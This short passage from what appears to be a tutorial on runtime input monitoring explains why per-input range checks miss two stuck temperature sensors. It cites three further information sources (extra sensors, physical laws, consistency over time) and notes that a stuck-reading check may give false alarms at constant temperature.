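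Checking inputs one at a time misses some faults. If both temperature sensors in the earlier example get stuck at 5, every reading is (5, 5), which lies in the middle of the hull. Detecting this requires other information, and Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan list three sources: additional sensors, physical laws and consistency over time. A check on how long the readings have stayed exactly the same would catch the stuck sensors, although it might also raise a false alarm when the machine is running at a constant temperature.
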